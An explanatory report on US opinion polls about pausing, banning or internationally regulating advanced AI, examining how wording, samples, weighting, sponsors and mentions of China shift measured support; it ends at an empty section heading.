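# American polling on AI treaties and pauses, and how support changes when China is mentioned

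## What the polls ask and how to read them

Since 2023, American pollsters have asked the public whether the United States should slow or stop the development of more powerful artificial intelligence, through its own laws or by agreement with other countries. In this report, "restraint" means any policy that slows, limits or halts this development, whether adopted by one country or several. Some pollsters ask about restraint without mentioning other countries. Others first tell respondents that China might take the lead, or ask whether China would keep an agreement. Support changes with the wording, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the pollster asked, who was polled, and who commissioned the poll.

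### The argument about China

Officials who oppose limits on AI say that China would gain from them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 starts from the claim that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. The research institute RAND cited that claim alongside its own survey in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), an analysis for the polling firm Change Research, lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who have warned that regulation could make the country lose its lead. According to the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats this as a safety issue and sees the real threat as any other nation setting the global standard.

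The argument depends on two factual claims, that American limits would slow American companies and that Chinese companies would use the time. Supporters of restraint can dispute either, but their usual answer is that both countries share the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese scholars together at the Capitol on April 30, 2026, to make that case. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, described their message as a joint warning about a shared challenge. Xue Lan, who heads the institute, asked for "safe zones" within the rivalry where the two sides could cooperate on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favor a deal modeled on Cold War nuclear arms control, with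 limits on both sides and ways to check them.

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Trump responded that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

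### Four kinds of restraint

A respondent who favors "limits on AI" may have any of four policies in mind. Domestic safety rules, such as tests before release or government review of the strongest models, bind companies that operate in the United States. They slow development only by the time it takes to comply. A pause goes further by temporarily halting the development of AI systems more powerful than those that exist. An American pause that holds whatever China does is the plainest form of unilateral restraint. A treaty with allies would add other countries but would not bind China, so the objection about China applies to it almost as strongly as to an American pause. Only a treaty that includes China would bring mutual restraint, meaning limits that the United States and China both accept. In a May 2026 statement, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders urged Trump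 and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping to make progress toward a treaty of this kind, which would ban superintelligence.

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to narrower measures, which do not slow the development of more powerful AI systems. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

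The September summit also made the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. Many pollsters use it to mean AI that outperforms people across most mental tasks. But CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole. Respondents to polls taken since then may think a question about banning future systems is about the chatbots on their phones.

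Majority support for one of the four policies does not imply majority support for another. Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 would pause AI whatever China did, 30 would pause only if China paused too, and 30 would not pause at all. A pollster would find 70 percent in favor of a treaty that includes China, but only 40 percent in favor of an American pause regardless of what China does. If the pollster asked only whether "AI development should pause", the result would fall between the two, because the 30 voters whose support depends on China would have to guess which pause was meant. Two policies can also draw their majorities from largely different people. If 60 percent back a treaty and 55 percent back domestic rules, as few as 15 percent may back both.

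Informed people also hold such mixed positions. In his September essay, Amodei separated what one company can do alone, what companies and governments in democracies can do together, and what might be possible with authoritarian governments. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for legislation to slow the pace and for safety talks with China, but rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pollster would record him as a supporter or an opponent of restraint, depending on the question.

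Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 percent chose the ban over no regulation, but 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety standards.

### Kinds of question

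The simplest form is the stand-alone question, in which the pollster asks about one policy without mentioning drawbacks or a rival. For example, a pollster might ask, "Do you support or oppose a two-year pause on building more powerful AI?" The answers record first reactions, but they don't show how many supporters would still favor the pause if it had drawbacks. In a variant, respondents agree or disagree with a statement. Survey researchers distrust this variant because some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. The AI Policy Institute used this agree-or-disagree form for three statements about keeping AI under human control.

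In a trade-off question, respondents must choose between two goals: "Which matters more to you, strict safety rules for AI or staying ahead of China?" The pollster assumes that the goals conflict, but not everyone agrees. Bessent told CNBC in November that a technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. A voter who agrees with him might choose staying ahead for the sake of safety, but the pollster would count that voter as putting safety second. Support also depends on how the pollster describes the harm to the American lead, since rules that "might" narrow it are easier to accept than rules that "would" end it.

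Questions that ask people to rate importance look similar to trade-off questions but don't force a choice. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. In the October 2026 poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control and, separately, to compete with China. A respondent can give both the highest rating, so high ratings for leadership are compatible with a majority choosing safety rules in a trade-off question. Swartz interprets the Change Research polls the same way, saying that voters hold both priorities and reveal which ranks higher only when they have to choose.

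Some pollsters measure changes in opinion with a before-and-after question, which they ask the same people twice, with an argument or fact in between: "Do you support a pause on AI? ... Some experts say China would use a pause to overtake the United States. Do you support a pause now?" Because the same people answer both times, a change in the sample's makeup cannot explain a change in the answers. But respondents may stick to their first answer to look consistent, or take the argument as a hint about what the pollster wants to hear. It also matters whether they hear one side or both, and which side comes last.

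A randomized survey experiment shows each respondent only one version of a question. The pollster randomly picks half the sample to answer "Should the United States pause AI development?" and asks the other half "Should the United States pause AI development even if China does not?" Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Splitting the sample reduces precision, however. If a pollster splits a simple random sample of 1,000 in two, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a China effect of 3 or 4 points would be indistinguishable from chance. Experiments on this subject need samples in the thousands unless the effect is very large.

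### Samples, weights and margins

A probability panel is a group of survey respondents recruited by random sampling, usually from a list of home addresses. Pew Research Center, NORC and RAND all run such panels. Members of an opt-in panel instead volunteer, often for small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers to make the sample resemble the population. The AI Policy Institute bought its June 2026 sample from Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in panels. Opt-in polls are cheap and quick, so groups with a particular question to ask tend to use them.

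If people under 35 make up 25 percent of voters but only 15 percent of a sample, weighting counts each of them as 1.67 people and each older respondent as somewhat less than one. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. Weighting corrects for these traits and whatever correlates with them, but not for other differences. People who join online panels may well know more about AI than others of the same age and education, and RAND found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it, even after controlling for sex, education and age. An opt-in sample could therefore overstate how much Americans care about leading in AI, even after weighting for age and education.

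The margin of error describes the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, where it is 3.1 points for a simple random sample of 1,007 people. The AI Policy Institute surveyed that many likely voters in June 2026 and reported a margin of 4.2 points. Dividing 4.2 by the unrounded 3.09 and squaring the result shows that the variance is about 1.85 times as large as in a simple random sample, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people. Uneven weights are the likely cause, because when a few respondents count for two or three people each, the result depends heavily on what those few happen to think. The group's September 2023 poll, which the polling company YouGov carried out, came closer to the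 precision of a simple random sample. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, the press release on it, gives a margin of 3.2 points for 1,118 voters, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of that size.

These margins apply to a single percentage from the full sample, and margins for subgroups are wider. The June 2026 poll included about 339 Republicans, and if their answers carry the same extra variance, the margin for them is about 7 points. The margin is also wider for a lead, which is the share choosing one answer minus the share choosing the opposite answer. In a poll like the June 2026 one, a 50 to 40 split is a 10-point lead with a margin of nearly 8 points.

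Even the wider margin of error is only partly justified for an opt-in poll, because the formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random. No margin of error accounts for mistakes in the weighting, either. The AI Policy Institute points to a check it made in 2023, when YouGov put some of the institute's questions to a separate sample in identical words and got similar results. This offers some reassurance about the institute's panel supplier, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could not have revealed a bias that the two panels share.

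Pollsters also survey different groups. The AI Policy Institute sampled likely voters in June, Change Research sampled registered voters, and the Associated Press and NORC sampled all adults. Some of the gap between two polls may come from whether they include people who do not vote.

Results also depend on whether a poll offers "not sure" as an answer. On six forced-choice questions in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, between 13 and 21 percent of respondents chose it. Without that option, undecided people have to pick a side. Suppose 48 percent support a treaty, 32 percent oppose it and 20 percent are unsure. If the poll drops "not sure", the result is 60 to 40 when the unsure divide like everyone else, and 58 to 42 when they divide evenly. If they all oppose the treaty because it is unfamiliar, it loses 48 to 52. A majority in one poll and a plurality in another can therefore reflect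 identical opinion. The lead, support minus opposition, is a safer basis for comparison, but the last case shows that it can also mislead. A middle answer can draw respondents away from either side in a similar way. The Associated Press and NORC let people say that the speed of AI development was "about right", and 27 percent did, according to Fortune.

### Who pays for the polls

Sponsors can usually shape the impression a poll gives without altering the numbers, because they decide which policies to ask about, which objections to include in the questions, and which result to put in the headline. Readers can guard against this by reading the toplines, which give the question wording and overall percentages, before the press release.

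Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute to press for oversight of catastrophic risks from AI. In its 2023 release on liability, the institute said it aimed to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to put pressure on lawmakers, who it argued had an incentive to support slowdown policies because most voters did. Colson said in the same release that voters worried about the advance of AI and not about falling behind China, so his organization has a stake in the comparison this report examines. By 2026 the institute was describing its work as independent research and said it used balanced wording and no items designed to push respondents. It also publishes full toplines, so readers can judge for themselves.

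Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, by contrast, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to strengthen America's position in its technological competition with China, and its case is stronger if the public cares about the American lead. America's New Majority Project belongs to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, who uses polling to look for positions on which conservatives can win broad majorities. Republican support for AI safety is useful to him if it is real, and a finding at odds with the party's leadership is more credible from his pollsters than from the AI Policy Institute's. RAND began its survey on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

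Pew Research Center, which the Pew Charitable Trusts fund, takes no positions on policy. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture that ran the October 2026 poll, serves a news agency with customers across the political spectrum. An inaccurate poll would hurt either organization more than any particular result would help it. Fox News's commentators mostly favor the president's party, which might raise doubts about its polls, but it hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to run them together, and the firms draw random samples from lists of registered voters.

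## Support for pauses, bans and treaties when China is not mentioned

In ten national polls between April 2023 and September 2026, 48 to 69 percent of respondents favored a pause in AI development when the question did not mention China. Much of the variation probably comes from wording, because the pollsters described different pauses and gave different reasons for them. Support for a halt falls to 20 to 30 percent when respondents can choose a milder option, such as slower development or mandatory safety standards.

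### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI and other technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On April 3, YouGov surveyed 20,810 people, who read a message in favor of a pause and then said whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported it and 13 percent opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group updated until January 2024.

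YouGov surveyed 1,000 citizens again on April 11 with modified questions, and 58 percent supported the pause while 23 percent opposed it. Support is unlikely to have fallen by 11 points in the eight days since the first April survey, so the change in wording is the more likely reason for the drop. In June, 56 percent of 2,000 respondents supported the pause and 20 percent opposed it.

The research organization Rethink Priorities compared three of YouGov's wordings from that spring and found that support varied only between 58 and 61 percent. One wording mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Another briefly stated the case against a pause, and 60 percent still supported a pause. A brief counterargument therefore seems to have reduced support very little, at least when it was not attributed to anyone and did not involve a rival country.

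Later in April, Rethink Priorities ran its own survey with a more neutral question to reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the pollster wants. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. It recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks.

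To turn these answers into estimates for all adults, Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each type of person, such as women over 65 with a college degree, is to support a pause. It then averages the estimates, weighting each type by its share of the population. The method has the same limits as ordinary weighting.

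In the survey, 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent did not know. Support was 7 points lower than YouGov's 58 percent, but Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer. Among people who took a side, 67 percent supported the pause in its survey and 72 percent in YouGov's April 11 survey. The more balanced description may therefore have lowered support by 4 or 5 points, though some of that difference could be due to the different samples.

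Many supporters were not especially worried about AI. 31 percent of adults expected it to do more harm than good, so at least 20 percent supported a pause without expecting net harm. In a separate question, 72 percent said they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities warned that the subject was new to most respondents and that some might be offering "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot. People who answer this way may well change their minds when they hear about a drawback.

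Even in 2023, though, respondents distinguished a limited pause from a general ban. In a March 2023 survey by the research company Public First, included in the AI Impacts list, 24 percent called "Banning new research into AI" a good idea and 48 percent called it a bad idea. In the same survey, 33 percent wanted to slow AI development, 39 percent wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11 percent wanted to speed it up.

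### Legal enforcement and a treaty

Respondents to the early questions may have pictured AI companies pausing voluntarily. Rethink Priorities suggested this as one reason it found no party difference on the pause, although Democrats were more favorable than others to regulation by a federal agency. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute removed the ambiguity by asking about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". According to AI Impacts, 49 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it.

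YouGov ran this poll from July 18 to 21 among 1,001 voters, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Among those who took a side, 66 percent supported the legal pause, almost the same share as in the Rethink Priorities survey. Legal enforcement does not appear to have reduced support much, although YouGov polled voters and Rethink Priorities surveyed all adults.

Many more of the same voters wanted to slow AI than to halt it by law. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow its development and deployment, so at least 23 percent wanted a slowdown but did not support a legally enforced pause. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's press release on the poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reports that 72 percent preferred slowing down and 8 percent speeding up. But the AI Impacts list gives the result of that question as 72 to 12. The 8 percent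 appears there under another question, in which 82 percent chose to "go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments. The press release seems to have combined figures from the two questions.

The AI Policy Institute has also asked about "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence (AI)", which 49 percent supported and 20 percent opposed, according to PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, and its list does not give the poll's date or sample size.

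The treaty had a slightly larger lead than the legally enforced pause, 29 points against 24. This would fit with fear of falling behind other countries holding down support for a pause, because a treaty would bind those countries too. But the two proposals also differ in what they would prohibit. The treaty would ban a kind of AI that did not yet exist, perhaps forever, while the pause would interrupt research already under way. Without the sample size for the treaty question, we also can't rule out that the difference is due to chance.

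PauseAI also lists a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organization, in which 69 percent supported a six-month pause and 63 percent supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. The ban had much more support than the AI Policy Institute's treaty, but the list does not show how many people opposed the ban or whether respondents could answer "not sure".

### Pausing AI that outperforms people

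By 2025, some pollsters were describing the AI systems to be paused by comparing them with humans. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4, 2025. It told them that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 percent favored the pause, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were not sure.

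Eighty percent of those who took a side therefore favored the pause, compared with 67 percent in the Rethink Priorities survey two years earlier. Opinion may have shifted, but the wording was also more favorable to the pause. Verasight attributed the proposal to experts, mentioned no critics, and said the pause would end once a condition was met, one that most people already wanted met. The sample was better than a typical opt-in poll's because Verasight recruits some of its panel by randomly sampling addresses and sending random text messages, and the rest online.

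The Future of Life Institute published a longer survey in October 2025. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, through text messages and an online panel. Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that companies intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters and critics disagreed about whether to build it. They then rated possible benefits, such as solving scientific problems, and possible risks, including human extinction.

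This approach has an advantage over a short question, because people who have never thought about superhuman AI learn what the term means. But the results show what people think just after reading a page about it and considering whether it might kill everyone. Most voters haven't done that, so the results are a weaker guide to what they would say if a candidate raised the subject.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until there is proof that people can control it safely. According to the news site Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent said it should never be built, and 34 percent said it should be built only after confirmation that it could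 be controlled and made safe. The institute released the survey alongside a public statement it had organized calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In another question in the survey, about advanced AI in general, 64 percent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, and at least 37 percent must have supported both, even though the two are incompatible. The 64 percent therefore includes people who would have been satisfied with regulation.

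The published findings do not mention China, but Bryson Gillette did ask about competition with other countries, and 59 percent of respondents thought it was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. If 64 percent supported an immediate pause, at least 23 percent held both views. These people had considered competition during the survey and still supported a pause, but Bryson Gillette did not ask them what should happen if other countries kept developing it.

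### Is AI moving too fast?

Since 2023, several pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article on the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, is the earliest source for this question. It reports that 30 percent of respondents thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent were uncertain, which leaves about 49 percent who thought it was too fast.

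In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 percent said so in March, in a survey of 6,594 people from online panels. A poll by The Economist and YouGov put the figure at 71 percent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

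The 64 percent in the October report by the Associated Press and NORC is thus in the middle of the 2026 range. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that NORC interviewed 2,140 members of its probability panel from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Only 8 percent thought that AI was developing too slowly, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

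| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported | 65% |

Americans have probably become more uneasy about the pace of AI since 2023, though no single pollster's figures cover the whole period. There is no sign of a further rise during 2026. NORC interviewed people for the AP-NORC poll about two weeks after Amodei called for slower progress, during heavy news coverage of the subject. Yet among respondents with a view, the share who said "too fast" was 10 points lower than in Pew's February survey. The two polls do not show a decline either, because the AP-NORC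 figures contain no "not sure" group, and undecided people who have to pick an answer may choose "about right".

### Slowing, stopping and pausing in September 2026

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on the network's September poll, described the public as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same preference when it gave people four statements about what AI companies in the United States should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

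Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults, also from September, found more support for a halt. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI was now so advanced that development should pause outright, according to the Futurism article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The other position Landymore mentions is to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits.

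The Politico and Quinnipiac results differ by 18 points, but they could both be right. People who want slower development could choose that answer in the Quinnipiac poll, but in a choice between pausing and continuing, they have to pick whichever is closer to their view. The two results agree if everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group and about four in ten of its "slow down" group would choose a pause over continuing.

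The progressive firm Data for Progress found much higher support when it polled more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

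Respondents had to accept or reject the pause and the permanent ban together, so it is unclear how popular either would be alone. The bill also specified what would end the pause, as did Verasight's question, which had nearly identical support at 67 percent. Recent news was probably not the main reason for the high figure. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning only one day before Data for Progress released the results, too late to influence many answers.

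### How support for a ban depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute has twice tested how a ban fares against other policies. It surveyed 1,228 people from online panels between January 19 and 21, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It offered the same choices to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems beyond existing ones, until research proved that such systems would be safe. In one question, the alternative to the ban was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal uses of AI. In another, it was a requirement that companies build safety and security measures into their most advanced models.

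| Alternative to the ban | Date | Ban | Alternative | Not sure | Ban, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | January 2025 | 48% | 18% | 34% | 73% |
| No regulation | June 2026 | 63% | 17% | 19% | 79% |
| Mandatory safety measures | January 2025 | 20% | 58% | 22% | 26% |
| Mandatory safety measures | June 2026 | 21% | 66% | 13% | 24% |

When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, support for a ban rose by 15 points in 17 months, while "not sure" fell by 15 points and support for no regulation barely changed. Among people who chose one of the two policies, the ban's share rose by only 6 points, from 73 to 79 percent. Given the two polls' published margins of error, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points, so the evidence for a real increase is weak. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, the ban's share fell from 26 to 24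 percent, well within the range of chance.

Much of the drop in "not sure" may be due to changes in the sample rather than people making up their minds. The June poll covered likely voters, who tend to follow politics more closely than other people, while the January toplines mention no such restriction. In June the institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and inattentive people may be especially likely to answer "not sure".

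The institute also reworded the options. In January the ban applied to systems "larger" than existing ones, and in June to "more powerful" ones. Respondents may find power more alarming than size. The January safety option required a government oversight board to certify a model before release. The June version dropped the board and added protection against AI "evading human control", which may have appealed more to people who dislike bureaucracy but fear losing control of AI.

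The two polls also differed in their earlier questions, which can influence answers to later ones. If the toplines follow the order of the questionnaire, the June respondents had already considered whether AI might escape human control and whether it needed an off switch, while the January respondents had mainly answered questions about cybersecurity, export controls and a federal AI safety institute. The June questions seem more likely to have increased support for a ban.

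Both polls also mentioned China before asking about the ban, and the January poll had respondents choose between two ways to keep the American lead. The ban questions did not mention China, but many respondents probably had it in mind when they answered.

These differences make it hard to compare January with June. They do not affect the comparison within each poll, where the same people answered both questions. In June, at least 42 percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over mandatory safety measures. They make up two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute concluded that these voters were rejecting an absence of rules more than asking for a prohibition.

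The institute asked the same voters a similar pair of questions about local data centers. Fifty-seven percent preferred a ban to having data centers without AI-specific rules, and 38 percent preferred a ban to having them with guardrails. The data center ban lost a third of its supporters when a regulated alternative was available, while the ban on more powerful AI lost two-thirds. Opposition to data centers appears firmer, perhaps because people can picture one near their home.

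The 21 percent figure understates how many people want to hold back dangerous AI. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. That is also a conditional ban, although it applies only to AI smarter than humans. The agree-or-disagree format, which offered no alternative policy, probably inflated the figure. But many who picked mandatory safety measures over a ban may have believed the measures would achieve the same thing.

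The wording encouraged that belief by describing a requirement for guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, as if engineers already knew how to build them. In its report on the poll, the institute notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown of AI systems as an open problem. A voter who knew this might see a ban as the only one of the two policies sure to work for now. The question therefore shows that most voters prefer effective safety measures to a ban, but not what they would want if such measures were unavailable.

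### Who would have to stop

Few of these questions specify who would have to pause. The 2023 open letter was addressed to all AI labs, so respondents who knew about it could reasonably have imagined a worldwide halt. The AI Policy Institute's phrases "legally enforced" and "made illegal" suggest an American law but do not rule out similar laws elsewhere. Verasight's question does not mention countries or companies.

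Restraint is popular even when the question makes clear that it would bind American companies. Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in the United States, and 77 percent of respondents wanted them to slow down or stop. Data for Progress asked about a bill in Congress, which 68 percent supported. But respondents could still have assumed that foreign companies would also slow down, or not thought about them at all.

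Verasight's 67 percent may include both people who pictured the United States stopping alone and people who pictured every country stopping. Only the first group supported stopping unilaterally, and the percentage does not show how large it is.

Opposition is just as ambiguous, since some of the 16 percent who opposed Verasight's pause may have done so because they expected China to continue, and they might support a pause that China joined. Support for mutual restraint could therefore be higher than the baseline figures suggest. The AI Policy Institute's treaty question comes closest to measuring that support, because a treaty must involve more than one country, but the wording that PauseAI quotes does not specify whether China would join.

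## Support for working with other countries on AI rules

When pollsters ask whether the United States should work with other countries on AI, more people choose cooperation than acting alone, by margins of 2 to 47 points. The margin depends partly on which countries respondents have in mind. Some pollsters name allies as the partners, while others mention only "other countries" and leave respondents to decide whether those include China.

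### Allies or "other countries"

Cooperation was most popular when the partners were friendly countries. In 2025 Gallup asked American adults how the country should develop its AI technology. According to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 42 percent preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 percent wanted the United States to work independently. The other 25 percent chose none of the three, and most were presumably unsure. Few Americans would count China as an ally or a friendly country, so respondents probably pictured countries such as Britain and Japan.

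In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries or act independently. Fifty-one percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose independence, a tie within the 3-point margin of error. Age made little difference, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Voters under 30 split 49 to 50, and those 65 and over favored coordination by 54 to 45. Party mattered more, with six in ten Democrats choosing coordination and six in ten Republicans choosing independence.

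The Fox News question did not define "other countries," but respondents may have thought of China. They were interviewed just after a summit between Trump and Xi, and were asked about it earlier in the interview. Fifty-two percent thought Xi had got more of what he wanted, and 46 percent thought Trump had. Those who thought Xi had done better had a new reason to prefer that the United States act independently.

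In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, comparing these to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Fifty-five percent were in favor, 26 percent were opposed and 19 percent were not sure. Before answering, they read an argument from each side. Supporters said that coordinating with allies would make standards more effective and stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. Opponents said that agreements could hold back American development and give foreign governments influence over American companies while China continued without restrictions. Respondents therefore probably pictured an agreement among allies that did not include China.

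| Poll | Partners | What the countries would share | Cooperate | Act alone, or oppose cooperation | No choice | Alone or opposed, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Allies and friendly countries | Development of AI | 61% | 14% | 25% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "Other countries", with allies mentioned in an argument | Safety standards | 55% | 26% | 19% | 32% |
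| Fox News, May 2026 | "Other countries" | Regulations | 51% | 49% | under 1% | 49% |

Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll were more enthusiastic about safety rules that did not involve other countries. They supported a formal federal safety review of advanced models by 65 to 19 percent and government safety testing by 59 to 23, leads of 46 and 36 points. The lead for shared international standards was 29 points. All three questions included an argument from each side, so the smaller lead could be due to the involvement of other countries or to the different counterargument. In the questions, critics of the domestic policies warned about government influence and slower innovation, while critics of international standards also warned about China.

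### Why 14 percent would act alone in one poll and 49 percent in another

The 35-point gap between Gallup and Fox News is far too large to be chance. One difference is how the pollsters treated undecided people. Fox News pressed respondents who wanted both options to pick one, and almost everyone gave an answer, whereas a quarter of Gallup's respondents chose none of its three options. If those people had divided like everyone else, the share for working independently would have risen only from 14 to 19 percent. Even if all of them had preferred independence, the share would have reached 39 percent, 10 points below the Fox News figure.

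Gallup also offered a middle option, working with the closest allies, which someone who trusts Britain but is wary of most other governments could choose. In the Fox News poll, that person had to choose between "other countries" in general and no countries at all. If all 19 percent who chose the closest allies would have preferred independence to working with "other countries", and the undecided had again divided like everyone else, independence would have had 33 of every 75 people with a view, or 44 percent, which is close to the Fox News result. If only half of the closest-allies group preferred independence, the figure would be 31 percent. The missing middle option could therefore explain much of the gap, but only if most people who chose it in Gallup's survey cared more about keeping other countries out than about bringing allies in.

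The number of options also affects how often careless respondents choose cooperation. Two of Gallup's three answers involved cooperation, so a person answering at random would choose it two times in three, compared with one in two in the Fox News poll.

The two pollsters also asked about different activities: developing AI with other countries and coordinating regulations with them. Partners in developing AI can contribute money, engineers and chip factories while the United States keeps its own laws. Coordinating regulations may mean accepting rules that foreign governments helped write. A voter could easily want Dutch chipmaking machines and Japanese investment without wanting European officials to influence how American companies test their models.

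The AI Policy Institute's question helps narrow down the causes because, like the Fox News question, it was about rules and "other countries". Among people who took a side, 32 percent opposed cooperation, 13 points above the comparable share in Gallup's survey and 17 points below the share in the Fox News poll. The shift from developing AI with allies to regulating it with other countries may account for the 13-point gap with Gallup, but the 17-point gap with Fox News must have other causes.

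The results may differ partly because the pollsters described the alternative differently. Fox News gave voters the option to "act independently", which sounds appealing in itself, while the AI Policy Institute offered only the option to oppose working with others. The institute's comparison with aviation safety may also have made cooperation seem routine, and its mention of allies may have reassured people who distrust other governments. The polls also differed in year and in the population surveyed, which may have affected the results. Only a randomized survey experiment could show how much each difference matters.

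### When cooperation means giving up control

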